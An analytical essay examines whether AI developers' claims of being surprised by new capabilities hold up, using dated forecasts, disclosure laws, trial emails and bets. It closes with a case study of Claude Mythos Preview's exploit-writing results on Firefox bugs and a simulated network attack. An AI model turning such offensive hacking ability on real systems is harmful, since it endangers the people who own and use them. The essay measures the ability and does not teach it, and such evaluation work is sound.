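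This record is dated, so if an AI model makes such a discovery in 2029, Anthropic can't plausibly say that its staff hadn't expected one. But 91% is the share of people who expect the result, and each of them might put the chance at 55% or at 99%, so the surprise formula doesn't apply to the figure. People can also argue about what counts as Nobel-level, and an answer about AI in general doesn't show what staff expect from the next Claude model.

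Google DeepMind has disclosed a trend that is closer to a forecast. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

A model can score above a trend without exceeding expectations. If Google had already decided to spend more on Argon, a sensible forecast based on that budget would also have been above the trend. To learn whether Argon's score surprised anyone, outsiders would need the score that Google predicted once it knew the budget. They would also need to know how much earlier models' scores had varied around the trend, since a model can score above it by chance.

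The same disclosure can help test claims about self-improvement. Google stated in a heading of its October report that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its better models and faster releases. Both statements could be true if AI had sped up parts of the work but not yet the whole, or if things changed after Argon. But if Google now says the speed-up came as a surprise, its October report will be better evidence for that claim than Sekhon's investment thesis.

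Anthropic also let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was accelerating its research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the study's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted some of the material. The estimate covers past progress, so it can't show whether Anthropic had expected that progress. It does weaken any later claim that further acceleration in 2027 was a surprise, because that acceleration would continue a trend the company already knew about.

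### Public forecasts with dates

OpenAI's warnings about hacking are a useful example because later results can be compared with them. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking contest in August 2025, and that OpenAI then saw rapid improvement. The company said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "high" level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three new models as having reached that level, which the company could hardly have claimed was a surprise after planning for it.

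A month later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported a bigger step. The night before, the company had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' tests that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The announcement's speed suggests that OpenAI wasn't sure of the result beforehand, but a company can prepare for a result it thinks likely and still wait for the tests. A June forecast of Astra's scores would be much better evidence of what OpenAI expected than the announcement's tone.

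Executives' forecasts are often clearer about dates than about abilities. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After six months, he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, while critics pointed to the much lower share across the industry. Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. That period has now begun, so Anthropic would find it hard to claim that such a model had arrived unexpectedly early.

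Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports Sam Altman's goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" at OpenAI by March 2028. In the same October 2025 livestream, he set a goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. In its July system card, OpenAI rated none of the GPT-5.6 models "high" for self-improvement, though it didn't test them against the intern-level goal. Both dates are goals, and Altman said OpenAI might miss them. A manager can set a target that she thinks has a 30% chance of success, so hitting it could still surprise her.

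### Laws and codes that require disclosure

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the right kind of forecast. Companies that sign it must sort dangerous capabilities into tiers and estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

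A company that followed the code properly would produce a dated capability forecast, which the EU's AI Office could read in full. The public would get at most a summary, from which the company could remove commercially sensitive information. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies define many of the tiers themselves. The estimates cover only severe risks, so companies would not have to forecast capabilities unrelated to those risks, such as translating Bengali.

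OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the code singles out. Any timeline estimates OpenAI makes under the code would belong in the complete version of a document like this.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require capability forecasts. Large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Williams and Freund think these quarterly summaries should contain much the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. The state can keep the summaries out of public records, so if a company did include a forecast, people outside government might not see it.

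SB 53 could still discourage some false claims of surprise. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it said a weapons-related ability was unexpected when its own forecast had put the chance at 80%. The rule does not cover false claims about abilities unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as writing poetry.

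New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty would produce a capability forecast, but an incident report could be a useful early record of what staff said about an event before the company settled on an explanation.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit wouldn't create a forecast either, but an auditor checking whether a company had followed its own policy might ask to see any forecasts the policy required. Such a check would have been more useful under Anthropic's old policy. Auditors would be the outsiders most likely to read these forecasts, but they normally can't disclose a client's confidential information.

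Employees who have read the forecasts are the remaining source of information about them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and can't all be relied on to share it voluntarily. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed.

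Anthropic now promises a channel for anonymous reports of policy violations and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law to the authorities. But Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement doesn't permit employees to publish confidential documents, and an employee who gave a newspaper an internal forecast could still lose their job. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over the same forecast.

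## Reconstructing expectations from emails, papers and bets

During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the two sides released hundreds of exhibits, including private emails, diary entries and text messages. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later accused it, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. A jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). In some of the emails, written in 2017, OpenAI's leaders told each other what they expected AI to do and by when.

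Outsiders can use emails, papers and bets to work out what a developer expected, even if the developer never registered a forecast. This is less reliable than using a registered forecast, because people wrote these records for other reasons and someone else has usually chosen which ones to release.

### How to rebuild an expectation

The work has five steps:

1. Collect records from before the result, including any that count against the conclusion you expect to reach.
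2. Date the records and the result. The date that matters is when the developer could first have known the result, which may be months before the announcement. An internal OpenAI email from January 2023 "predicting" GPT-4's exam scores, for example, might just be reporting them, because the model had finished training five months earlier.
3. Turn each record into a statement that could be false, with a deadline. If the wording is vague, write down a strict reading and a generous one before looking up what happened.
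4. Score the statements. If the author gave a probability, the surprise formula applies. Otherwise, all one can do is count hits and misses and try out a few probabilities that the author might have had in mind.
5. Compare the reconstructed expectation with what the same people said later.

Some kinds of record are easier to distort than others. Here they are in rough order, from hardest to easiest:

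| Record | How hindsight or motive can get in |
|---|---|
| Bets and spending | Lying costs money, but people also bet for publicity and spend to hedge |
| Private messages | The author doesn't know the result, but may be trying to persuade the reader |
| Papers | Authors usually write the introduction after seeing the results |
| Interviews | The speaker relies on memory and has an audience to please |
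| Memoirs and oral histories | The same problems, often after many years and with a reputation at stake |

The order applies only when the interview or memoir came after the result. An interview given before the result is better evidence of what developers expected than a private email written after it.

Bets can also show how likely someone thought an outcome was. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet the AI critic Gary Marcus that AI would manage at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, with the money going to charity. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so if he cared only about the money, he must have thought his chance of winning was at least that high.

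### What OpenAI's research chief expected in 2017

In a blog post about the dispute, OpenAI (2024) published two long emails from Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research. He sent them to Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, and Brockman on 12 June and 12 July 2017. OpenAI was working on Dota 2, a video game normally played by two teams of five, and had started with a one-against-one version. It was also training a robot hand and trying to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the model.

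| Sutskever's forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will solve one-against-one Dota | 12 July 2017 | About a month late |
| A robot hand will solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate Chinese exercise balls | 12 December 2017 | Missed; it solved a cube in October 2019 |
| OpenAI will completely solve adversarial examples | End of August 2017 | Missed |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Missed |
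| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Depends on what counts as AI |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed by about five years |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Arguably correct |
| Deep learning hardware gets 10 times faster every year | 2021 or 2022 | Missed by a very wide margin |

Scoring several of these forecasts takes judgement. On the day the Dota forecast fell due, Sutskever reported that the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America, but that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". On 11 August the bot beat a leading professional on stage. Players soon found odd tactics that defeated it, so on a strict reading of "solve", it had still not done so in August.

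The theorem is harder to score. In October 2019 four researchers settled the last open case of Keller's conjecture, a problem from 1930 about tiling space with cubes, using a program that searched an enormous set of logical possibilities. Many people would call this program, an automated reasoner, AI, but it had learned nothing from data. Sutskever was writing about neural networks and presumably wouldn't have counted it.

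In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot whose replies human judges rated as sensible and specific 79% of the time, compared with 86% for people, which seems convincing enough. The forecast for programming competitions was much too early. DeepMind's AlphaCode was about as good as a median competitor in 2022, and an OpenAI system first solved all the problems at the world finals of the main university contest in September 2025.

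The hardware forecast was the worst. Ten times a year for four or five years makes a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, whereas Nvidia's best chip of 2022 did the relevant arithmetic about eight times as fast as its best chip of 2017. (Companies also learned to use far more chips at once, but Sutskever was predicting faster hardware.)

Sutskever gave no probabilities. He used "will" in the first three forecasts and "should" in most of the others. If "will" meant 90% and the three forecasts were independent, the chance of missing all three deadlines was one in a thousand. If it meant 60%, the chance was 6.4%. So either he was badly overconfident or he used "will" very loosely.

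In nearly all of these errors, Sutskever expected AI to improve faster than it did. He would therefore find it hard to claim that the arrival of a convincing chatbot by 2020 had surprised him. But the abilities that OpenAI later called surprising, such as GPT-2's French, aren't on his list, and neither email mentions training a model to predict text. In June he described self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with each other, as "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and the OpenAI language work in that email consisted of getting such agents to invent a language. His emails would therefore support a claim that he hadn't expected text prediction to get so far ahead of self-play.

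### How much weight the emails can bear

Sutskever had a good reason to sound optimistic when he forecast that bigger computers would solve every problem, because he was asking for money. In June he wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs (the chips it trained models on) within a month or two. In July, in an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI", he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run them.

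The three-year forecasts are partly a sales pitch. The short-term ones are harder to explain this way. Musk, a donor, received regular updates and would know by September, seven weeks later, whether OpenAI had solved adversarial examples, so a false promise would have been a poor way to impress him.

Brockman's personal notes suggest that the optimism was real, because he was writing for himself and had nobody to persuade. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, January 2026) includes part of his notes from 6 November 2017, in which he wrote, "hypothesis: after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". The robot hand was due in five weeks and the five-against-five Dota bot didn't exist yet, but he was planning OpenAI's fundraising around both. The hand still wasn't ready in December 2018, when Altman told Musk, in an email that OpenAI also published, that all three robot tricks would come in the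 first quarter of 2019.

A second problem is that each side selected which documents to publish or quote. OpenAI published the 2017 emails, with some passages blacked out, to show that Musk had known the project would need billions of dollars. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's notes to show that he had planned to deceive Musk. OpenAI accused them of cherry-picking and replied with longer extracts, which it had also chosen. This selection is a serious problem for questions about who promised what to whom. It probably matters less for forecasts of capabilities such as robot hands, because neither side was trying to prove anything about them. OpenAI also left in several forecasts that make its former research chief look foolish, with no obvious benefit to itself.

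Microsoft's emails show how well-informed outsiders judged the same work. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for computing power for five-against-five Dota. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), Altman said the project would need about $300 million of computing at list prices and would "lead to major new breakthroughs". GeekWire quotes him telling Nadella it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Nadella told colleagues he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, though he thought it was pushing AI harder than anyone else using Microsoft's computers. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year before and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

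Microsoft turned the project down, but that isn't strong evidence that it had low expectations. Although the company was deciding about its own money, the executive who called the deal a "non-starter" was objecting to the price. Microsoft could have believed Altman's pitch and still refused to pay that much.

### A surprise claim under oath

Brockman said at the 2026 trial that he had been surprised, and these records can be used to check his claim. Lawler and Lopatto (2026) report in The Verge that he said the first Dota bot ran on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and the bot got twice as good. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did", he said.

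By June 2017 Sutskever clearly didn't expect the gains to taper off soon. He wrote that adding computing power improved the bot, that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that the five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. But he also wrote that each experiment already used more than 1,000 cores. Going from 16 cores to about 1,000 takes six doublings, or six weeks at Brockman's pace. The team could easily have started with doubts in the spring and lost them by June.

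In an older email, from February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI was held back by a lack of key ideas, and that computers might be too slow as well, "but we can't tell". He wrote that big clusters of machines were worth having but played "a less important role" than good researchers. Sixteen months later he thought computing power was nearly everything. The Dota results are an obvious possible reason for the change. The documents therefore support the surprise claim, at least for Sutskever. No published document shows what Brockman expected in the first weeks.

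Brockman did have a motive. OpenAI needed to explain why a charity had turned itself into a business, and an unexpected discovery that AI needed enormous computers is a good explanation. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) told the court that more computing power had improved the Dota bot "seemingly without limit". The 2017 emails contain nothing so sweeping. In the same filing, OpenAI said the founders had estimated that they would need $10 billion to develop AGI. Sutskever's July email had given that figure as an upper limit, and only for hardware ("less than $10B in hardware").

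### What the trial added

The Musk v. Altman trial produced few new capability forecasts. The judge told the jury that this "isn't a technical case", as The Information reports, and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which cover the first three days of releases, are mostly about money and control of the company.

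Two of the emails contain forecasts. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote that Tesla could sell a lot of cars with "a functioning full self-driving solution in ~2-3 years". Three years later Tesla's drivers still had to watch the road. In December 2018 Musk wrote that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", the probability of OpenAI being relevant next to Google and its subsidiary DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI seven months later, so the condition arguably failed and nobody can score the forecast against OpenAI's later success.

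Sworn testimony is a weaker record than the exhibits. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, from October 2025, he repeatedly couldn't remember details of events less than two years old, including who had asked him to write a 52-page memo. On another point, he said he had believed at the time that he knew the facts, but had since realized that he had only heard them second-hand. Witnesses may also have a stake in the case. Musk was suing Brockman, who testified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), that Musk had called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. If Musk said this, he expected little of language models.

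Microsoft executives gave different reasons for the company's first investment in OpenAI in an email and a later deposition. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models. According to GeekWire, Nadella said in his deposition years later that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. Both reasons may be true, and Scott's email did discuss Microsoft's difficulty in copying one of Google's language models. But the deposition makes it sound as if Microsoft foresaw which technology would win, while the email reads more like fear of a competitor.

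### GPT-3 and the hypothesis in its paper

Papers have reliable publication dates, but by the time researchers publish, they have seen the results and may have rewritten their expectations to match them.

GPT-3's few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, is a good test case. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by a large group of Stanford researchers, described this ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". But the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), notes that loss falls smoothly as models grow, calls it plausible that learning from the prompt would improve in a similar way, and describes training a model with 175 billion parameters to test this hypothesis.

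Earlier records suggest that OpenAI's researchers hypothesized that larger models would learn better from examples in the prompt before they saw GPT-3's results. In February 2019 the GPT-2 team had tested translation by putting pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt as examples, so OpenAI knew that a model could use examples this way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020 by a group at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, predicted that larger models would keep improving and warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

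The experiment itself is further evidence. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them with no examples, one example and many. A team that wanted only the best possible model would have had little use for the seven smaller ones, whereas a team asking whether few-shot learning improves with scale needs them. (It would also need them to fit a scaling law, so this isn't conclusive.)

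The Stanford group were right that nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from prompts, but wrong that nobody had anticipated that it would. It is unclear how strongly the team believed the hypothesis, because "plausible" could mean 30% or 80%. At 30%, the result would still have carried 1.7 bits of surprise. The hypothesis was also about an average across many tasks, so Amodei could have expected few-shot learning to improve without expecting the model to write Python.

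### The sentiment neuron, then and later

OpenAI researchers trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. In April 2017 they announced that a single unit, which they called the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was favourable, and wrote that they were "very surprised" by what the network had learned.

Sutskever, who worked on the project, gave a different account in a public conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2023. He said he had believed since OpenAI's early days that a model that predicts data well enough must discover the hidden structure in it, and that the sentiment neuron had validated this idea. A listener could take this for hindsight bias, with Sutskever remembering a surprise as a confirmation.

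But in June 2016, ten months before the sentiment neuron result, a group of OpenAI researchers wrote in a blog post, *Generative models*, that such a model has far fewer parameters than the amount of data it is trained on, so it has to discover the essence of the data to generate more of it. That is very close to the belief Sutskever described. The two accounts are also reasonably compatible, because the team could have expected the network to learn something about sentiment and still been surprised to find it all in one unit, where a person could read it off.

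Sutskever's later account probably exaggerates how much text prediction mattered to him at the time. In the February 2016 email he listed unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels) among the unsolved problems and added that AI researchers were "doing pretty badly with language right now". In July 2017, three months after the sentiment neuron, he gave Musk a list of key ideas that AI still lacked and expected researchers to find the right algorithm by experimenting with competing agents. Text prediction seems to have been one promising idea among several. By December 2018 it had clearly become a higher priority. Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language, and hoped to generate short stories and build "a good dialogue bot" in 2019. Two months later OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a story about unicorns that the model had written, but the good dialogue bot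 took longer.

### Wagers and forecasts about the olympiad

When OpenAI announced its olympiad gold in July 2025, Alexander Wei of the winning team recalled that his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had asked him in 2021 to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei had predicted a score of 30% on MATH, the benchmark in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Models passed 50% within a year.

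Wei's account of his 2021 forecast is better evidence than a vague memory of having been sceptical, because it has a number and a date, and because a researcher has no obvious reason to invent a forecast that was so wrong. But he gave the account after winning, when the size of the error made the achievement more impressive. He was also a student at Berkeley in 2021, so the forecast isn't evidence of what OpenAI expected. By the spring of 2025 he thought gold might be possible within a couple of months.

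Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI until early 2021, had been arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about how suddenly AI would improve. In February 2022 Christiano publicly posted the terms of a bet on whether AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. He gave it less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. At those limits the result carried 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. They staked their reputations rather than money, but because they had agreed the terms publicly in advance, neither could later change his account of what he had expected. Christiano's number is also close to the experts' average in the summer 2022 forecasting tournament, but it is little evidence of opinion at OpenAI in June 2025.

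People who run labs rarely make forecasts this specific. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, did so at the end of 2011, when he published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Given that forecast, he could hardly claim to be surprised if human-level AI arrived before 2030.

### What surprised OpenAI about ChatGPT

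People often cite ChatGPT as a technology that astonished its own makers. In early 2023, several of them told MIT Technology Review that they were surprised by how many people used it. John Schulman, who led the work, said he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, with the highest guess at 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. A betting pool would normally rank at the top of the table of records, but this one became public through a single employee's recollection, so it ranks much lower.

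OpenAI's shortage of computers is harder evidence that demand for ChatGPT surprised it. In messages GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Altman told Nadella in January 2023 that "we are just so out of capacity". About two weeks later he said that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. A company that had expected this demand would presumably have arranged for more computers or delayed the launch.

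None of this shows surprise at what ChatGPT could do. Altman described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, and outside programmers had been paying to use closely related models for months. By the launch on 30 November, OpenAI's staff had also had GPT-4, a much stronger model, for three months. They had less reason than almost anyone to be impressed by ChatGPT, which may be why they underestimated its effect on other people.

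ChatGPT is a good example of how badly a developer can predict what the public will do with an existing capability, but it is not evidence that capabilities are unpredictable. This matters for safety too, since a company that expects 100,000 users will prepare for fewer kinds of misuse than a much larger public will think of.

### Oral histories, books and private memos

*The Scaling Era* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel and Gavin Leech, is an oral history assembled from Patel's interviews with AI researchers and executives. It is most useful for the forecasts they made in those interviews. In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which turned out about right. When the same people describe what they believed in 2015, they are relying on memories that a decade of success may have made more flattering.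 The book arranges its extracts by subject, so scoring a forecast requires checking the original interview for the date and the question.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI based on internal documents and about 300 interviews, many with current and former employees. Witnesses who disagree can correct one another, but having many of them does less to correct for hindsight, because they all know how events turned out. Some had left on bad terms, and OpenAI declined to cooperate, so the book has less of its managers' account. The messages and documents that Hao quotes are better evidence of what people expected at the time than the interviewees' recollections.

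A private memo could in principle be better evidence than any of these. Amodei has said in interviews that in 2017 he wrote a document at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he describes it, he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, such as computing power, the amount and quality of data, and training time. He wrote it for colleagues, years before anyone could know whether he was right. But the public knows the memo mainly from his own descriptions, and he now runs a company built on the idea. Until people can read the dated original, his account of it is no stronger evidence than other recollections given in interviews.

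Sutskever's emails show that a person can be right about the importance of computing power and wrong about nearly everything it would do by 2020. If Amodei's memo names particular abilities and years, readers could likewise compare its predictions with what happened. If it contains only the general argument, it would show only that he expected bigger models to be better.

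## A recent case: the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (programs that use them). The company did not release it to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), it gave a preview only to selected technology and security companies because it feared what others might do with the model.

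The same day, Anthropic's red team, which tests how dangerous the company's models could be, published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and said they had "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

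### What the claim asserts

This is a claim that the ability came without targeted training, which doesn't imply that anyone was surprised. A company can be confident that a model will learn a skill it wasn't specifically trained for, as developers now are about grammatical English. The post even comes close to denying surprise. Its conclusion says "it should be no surprise" that language models are getting much better at writing exploits, since this mostly involves combining well-understood techniques.

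Two other remarks are closer to claims of surprise. The post says that the capabilities "emerged very quickly", which is about timing. Logan Graham, who leads the red team, told Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different", as quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. So the team noticed the ability long before any outsider could have. But Graham didn't say how different he had expected the model to be.

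The claim about training is also vague. "Explicitly" could mean that the training included no security tasks, that it included some but none that rewarded a working exploit, or only that nobody set out to build a good hacker. The scope of "these capabilities" is unclear too. The paragraphs just before that phrase are mostly about exploits, but the post also covers finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had deliberately trained an earlier model to do.

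### What the tests measured

Anthropic's most striking result compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave the model crashes Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The model had to turn one into an exploit that could read and copy a secret. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already fixed the bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials, or 72%, and got partway in another 29.

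Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from, so a model that learned to exploit just those two could go from almost no successes to a high score. When Anthropic removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 used one, and did so unreliably.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty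 for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

How big the jump from Opus 4.6 looks depends on how strict the scoring is:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 |
| Open-source programs: complete takeovers | 0 | 10 |
| Open-source programs: crashes at the two mildest levels | 150–175 at the first, about 100 at the second | 595 at both levels together |
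| AISI's network simulation: completed | 0 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's network simulation: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| CyberGym: reproducing known vulnerabilities | 67% | 83% |

The all-or-nothing scores jump from almost nothing, while the scores that give partial credit rise more modestly. Barak's hurdle argument fits this well. Suppose that an exploit takes ten steps and every one has to work. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in 74%. (The ten steps are invented, but the two results are close to the Firefox scores.)

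Anthropic's own tests already gave some partial credit for exploits. The Firefox test counted partial control as half a success, and the company regularly graded crashes in open-source programs on a five-level scale, where Opus 4.6 got past the second level only once. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's red team, reports results on ExploitBench, a more detailed outside test that arrived after the launch. ExploitBench divides exploit development into 16 capabilities and covers 41 old vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the vulnerabilities. No other model reached it on any with the standard setup, though one did on two with its own special tools. But Opus 4.6 had begun to make progress on the intermediate levels, which earlier Claude models hadn't.

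So there was a warning sign, but it came very late. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days later, on 24 February. Even if the red team had been able to run ExploitBench on Opus 4.6 before its release, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have already been in training.

### What Anthropic had trained for and expected

Anthropic had deliberately worked on related skills the year before. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published that October, says that Claude's earlier hacking skills were "byproducts" of building a generally useful assistant, but that the company no longer wanted to rely on general progress. While developing Claude Sonnet 4.5, it therefore assigned a small research team to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities, fixing them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team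 "deliberately avoided" work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

If Anthropic reused that training for Mythos Preview, as companies often do with methods that worked, the April claim is true of writing exploits but misleading about finding vulnerabilities. Testing simulated networks also sounds a lot like AISI's 32-step simulation. The system card doesn't settle whether Anthropic reused the training, because it describes the training data only as a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

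If the company did keep advanced exploitation out of the training, the result is more worrying than if it had trained the model for exploitation, because it would have tried to improve only the model's defensive skills and improved its offensive ones anyway. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this could happen because the improvements that help a model fix vulnerabilities also help it exploit them.

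Several of Anthropic's earlier statements show that it expected rapid progress in hacking:

- By mid-2025, Anthropic had reported that language models without special security training could carry out attacks in several stages on networks of dozens of computers, if researchers gave them the right toolkit.
- In October 2025 the company wrote that progress "could become quite fast". On the Cybench hacking test, its models' success rate with ten attempts had doubled in six months, from 35.9% to 76.5%.
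- On 5 February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that language models "may soon exceed the speed and scale of even expert human researchers" at finding new vulnerabilities. The same day Graham said, in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), "we expect them to get much better still".
- On 6 March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, wrote that models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, but that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

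The March statement predicts the right ability, and Mythos Preview closed much of the gap within weeks. But the statement is weak evidence of foresight, because Anthropic's staff had by then been using an early version of the model for ten days. All five people who wrote it also worked on the April post, and they may have been describing what they had already seen or what colleagues had told them.

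The April post quotes only one sentence from the March post, which says that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It uses the sentence to show how quickly this had changed. A reader who saw only that sentence wouldn't know that the red team had predicted the change in the next paragraph of the March post.

The February statements are better evidence of prior expectations because they came before staff began using the model widely, although the people training it may already have seen promising signs. But the statements are too vague to score as predictions. "Much better" could describe a rise from 2 Firefox exploits to either 20 or 181, and neither statement gives a probability or a deadline.

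In 2025 Anthropic also helped develop a benchmark that measures how much money a model can steal, in simulation, by exploiting smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). The original post reported that the amount was doubling every 1.1 months, a rate that would increase it almost 2,000-fold in a year. The researchers expected the trend to level off eventually, but Cheng and colleagues found in May 2026 that it had sped up to a doubling every 0.7 months. A few valuable contracts can dominate the total, so it is a poor guide to how well a model can exploit browsers. Still, anyone at Anthropic who had read the post knew that the company's models were getting better at one kind of exploit very quickly.

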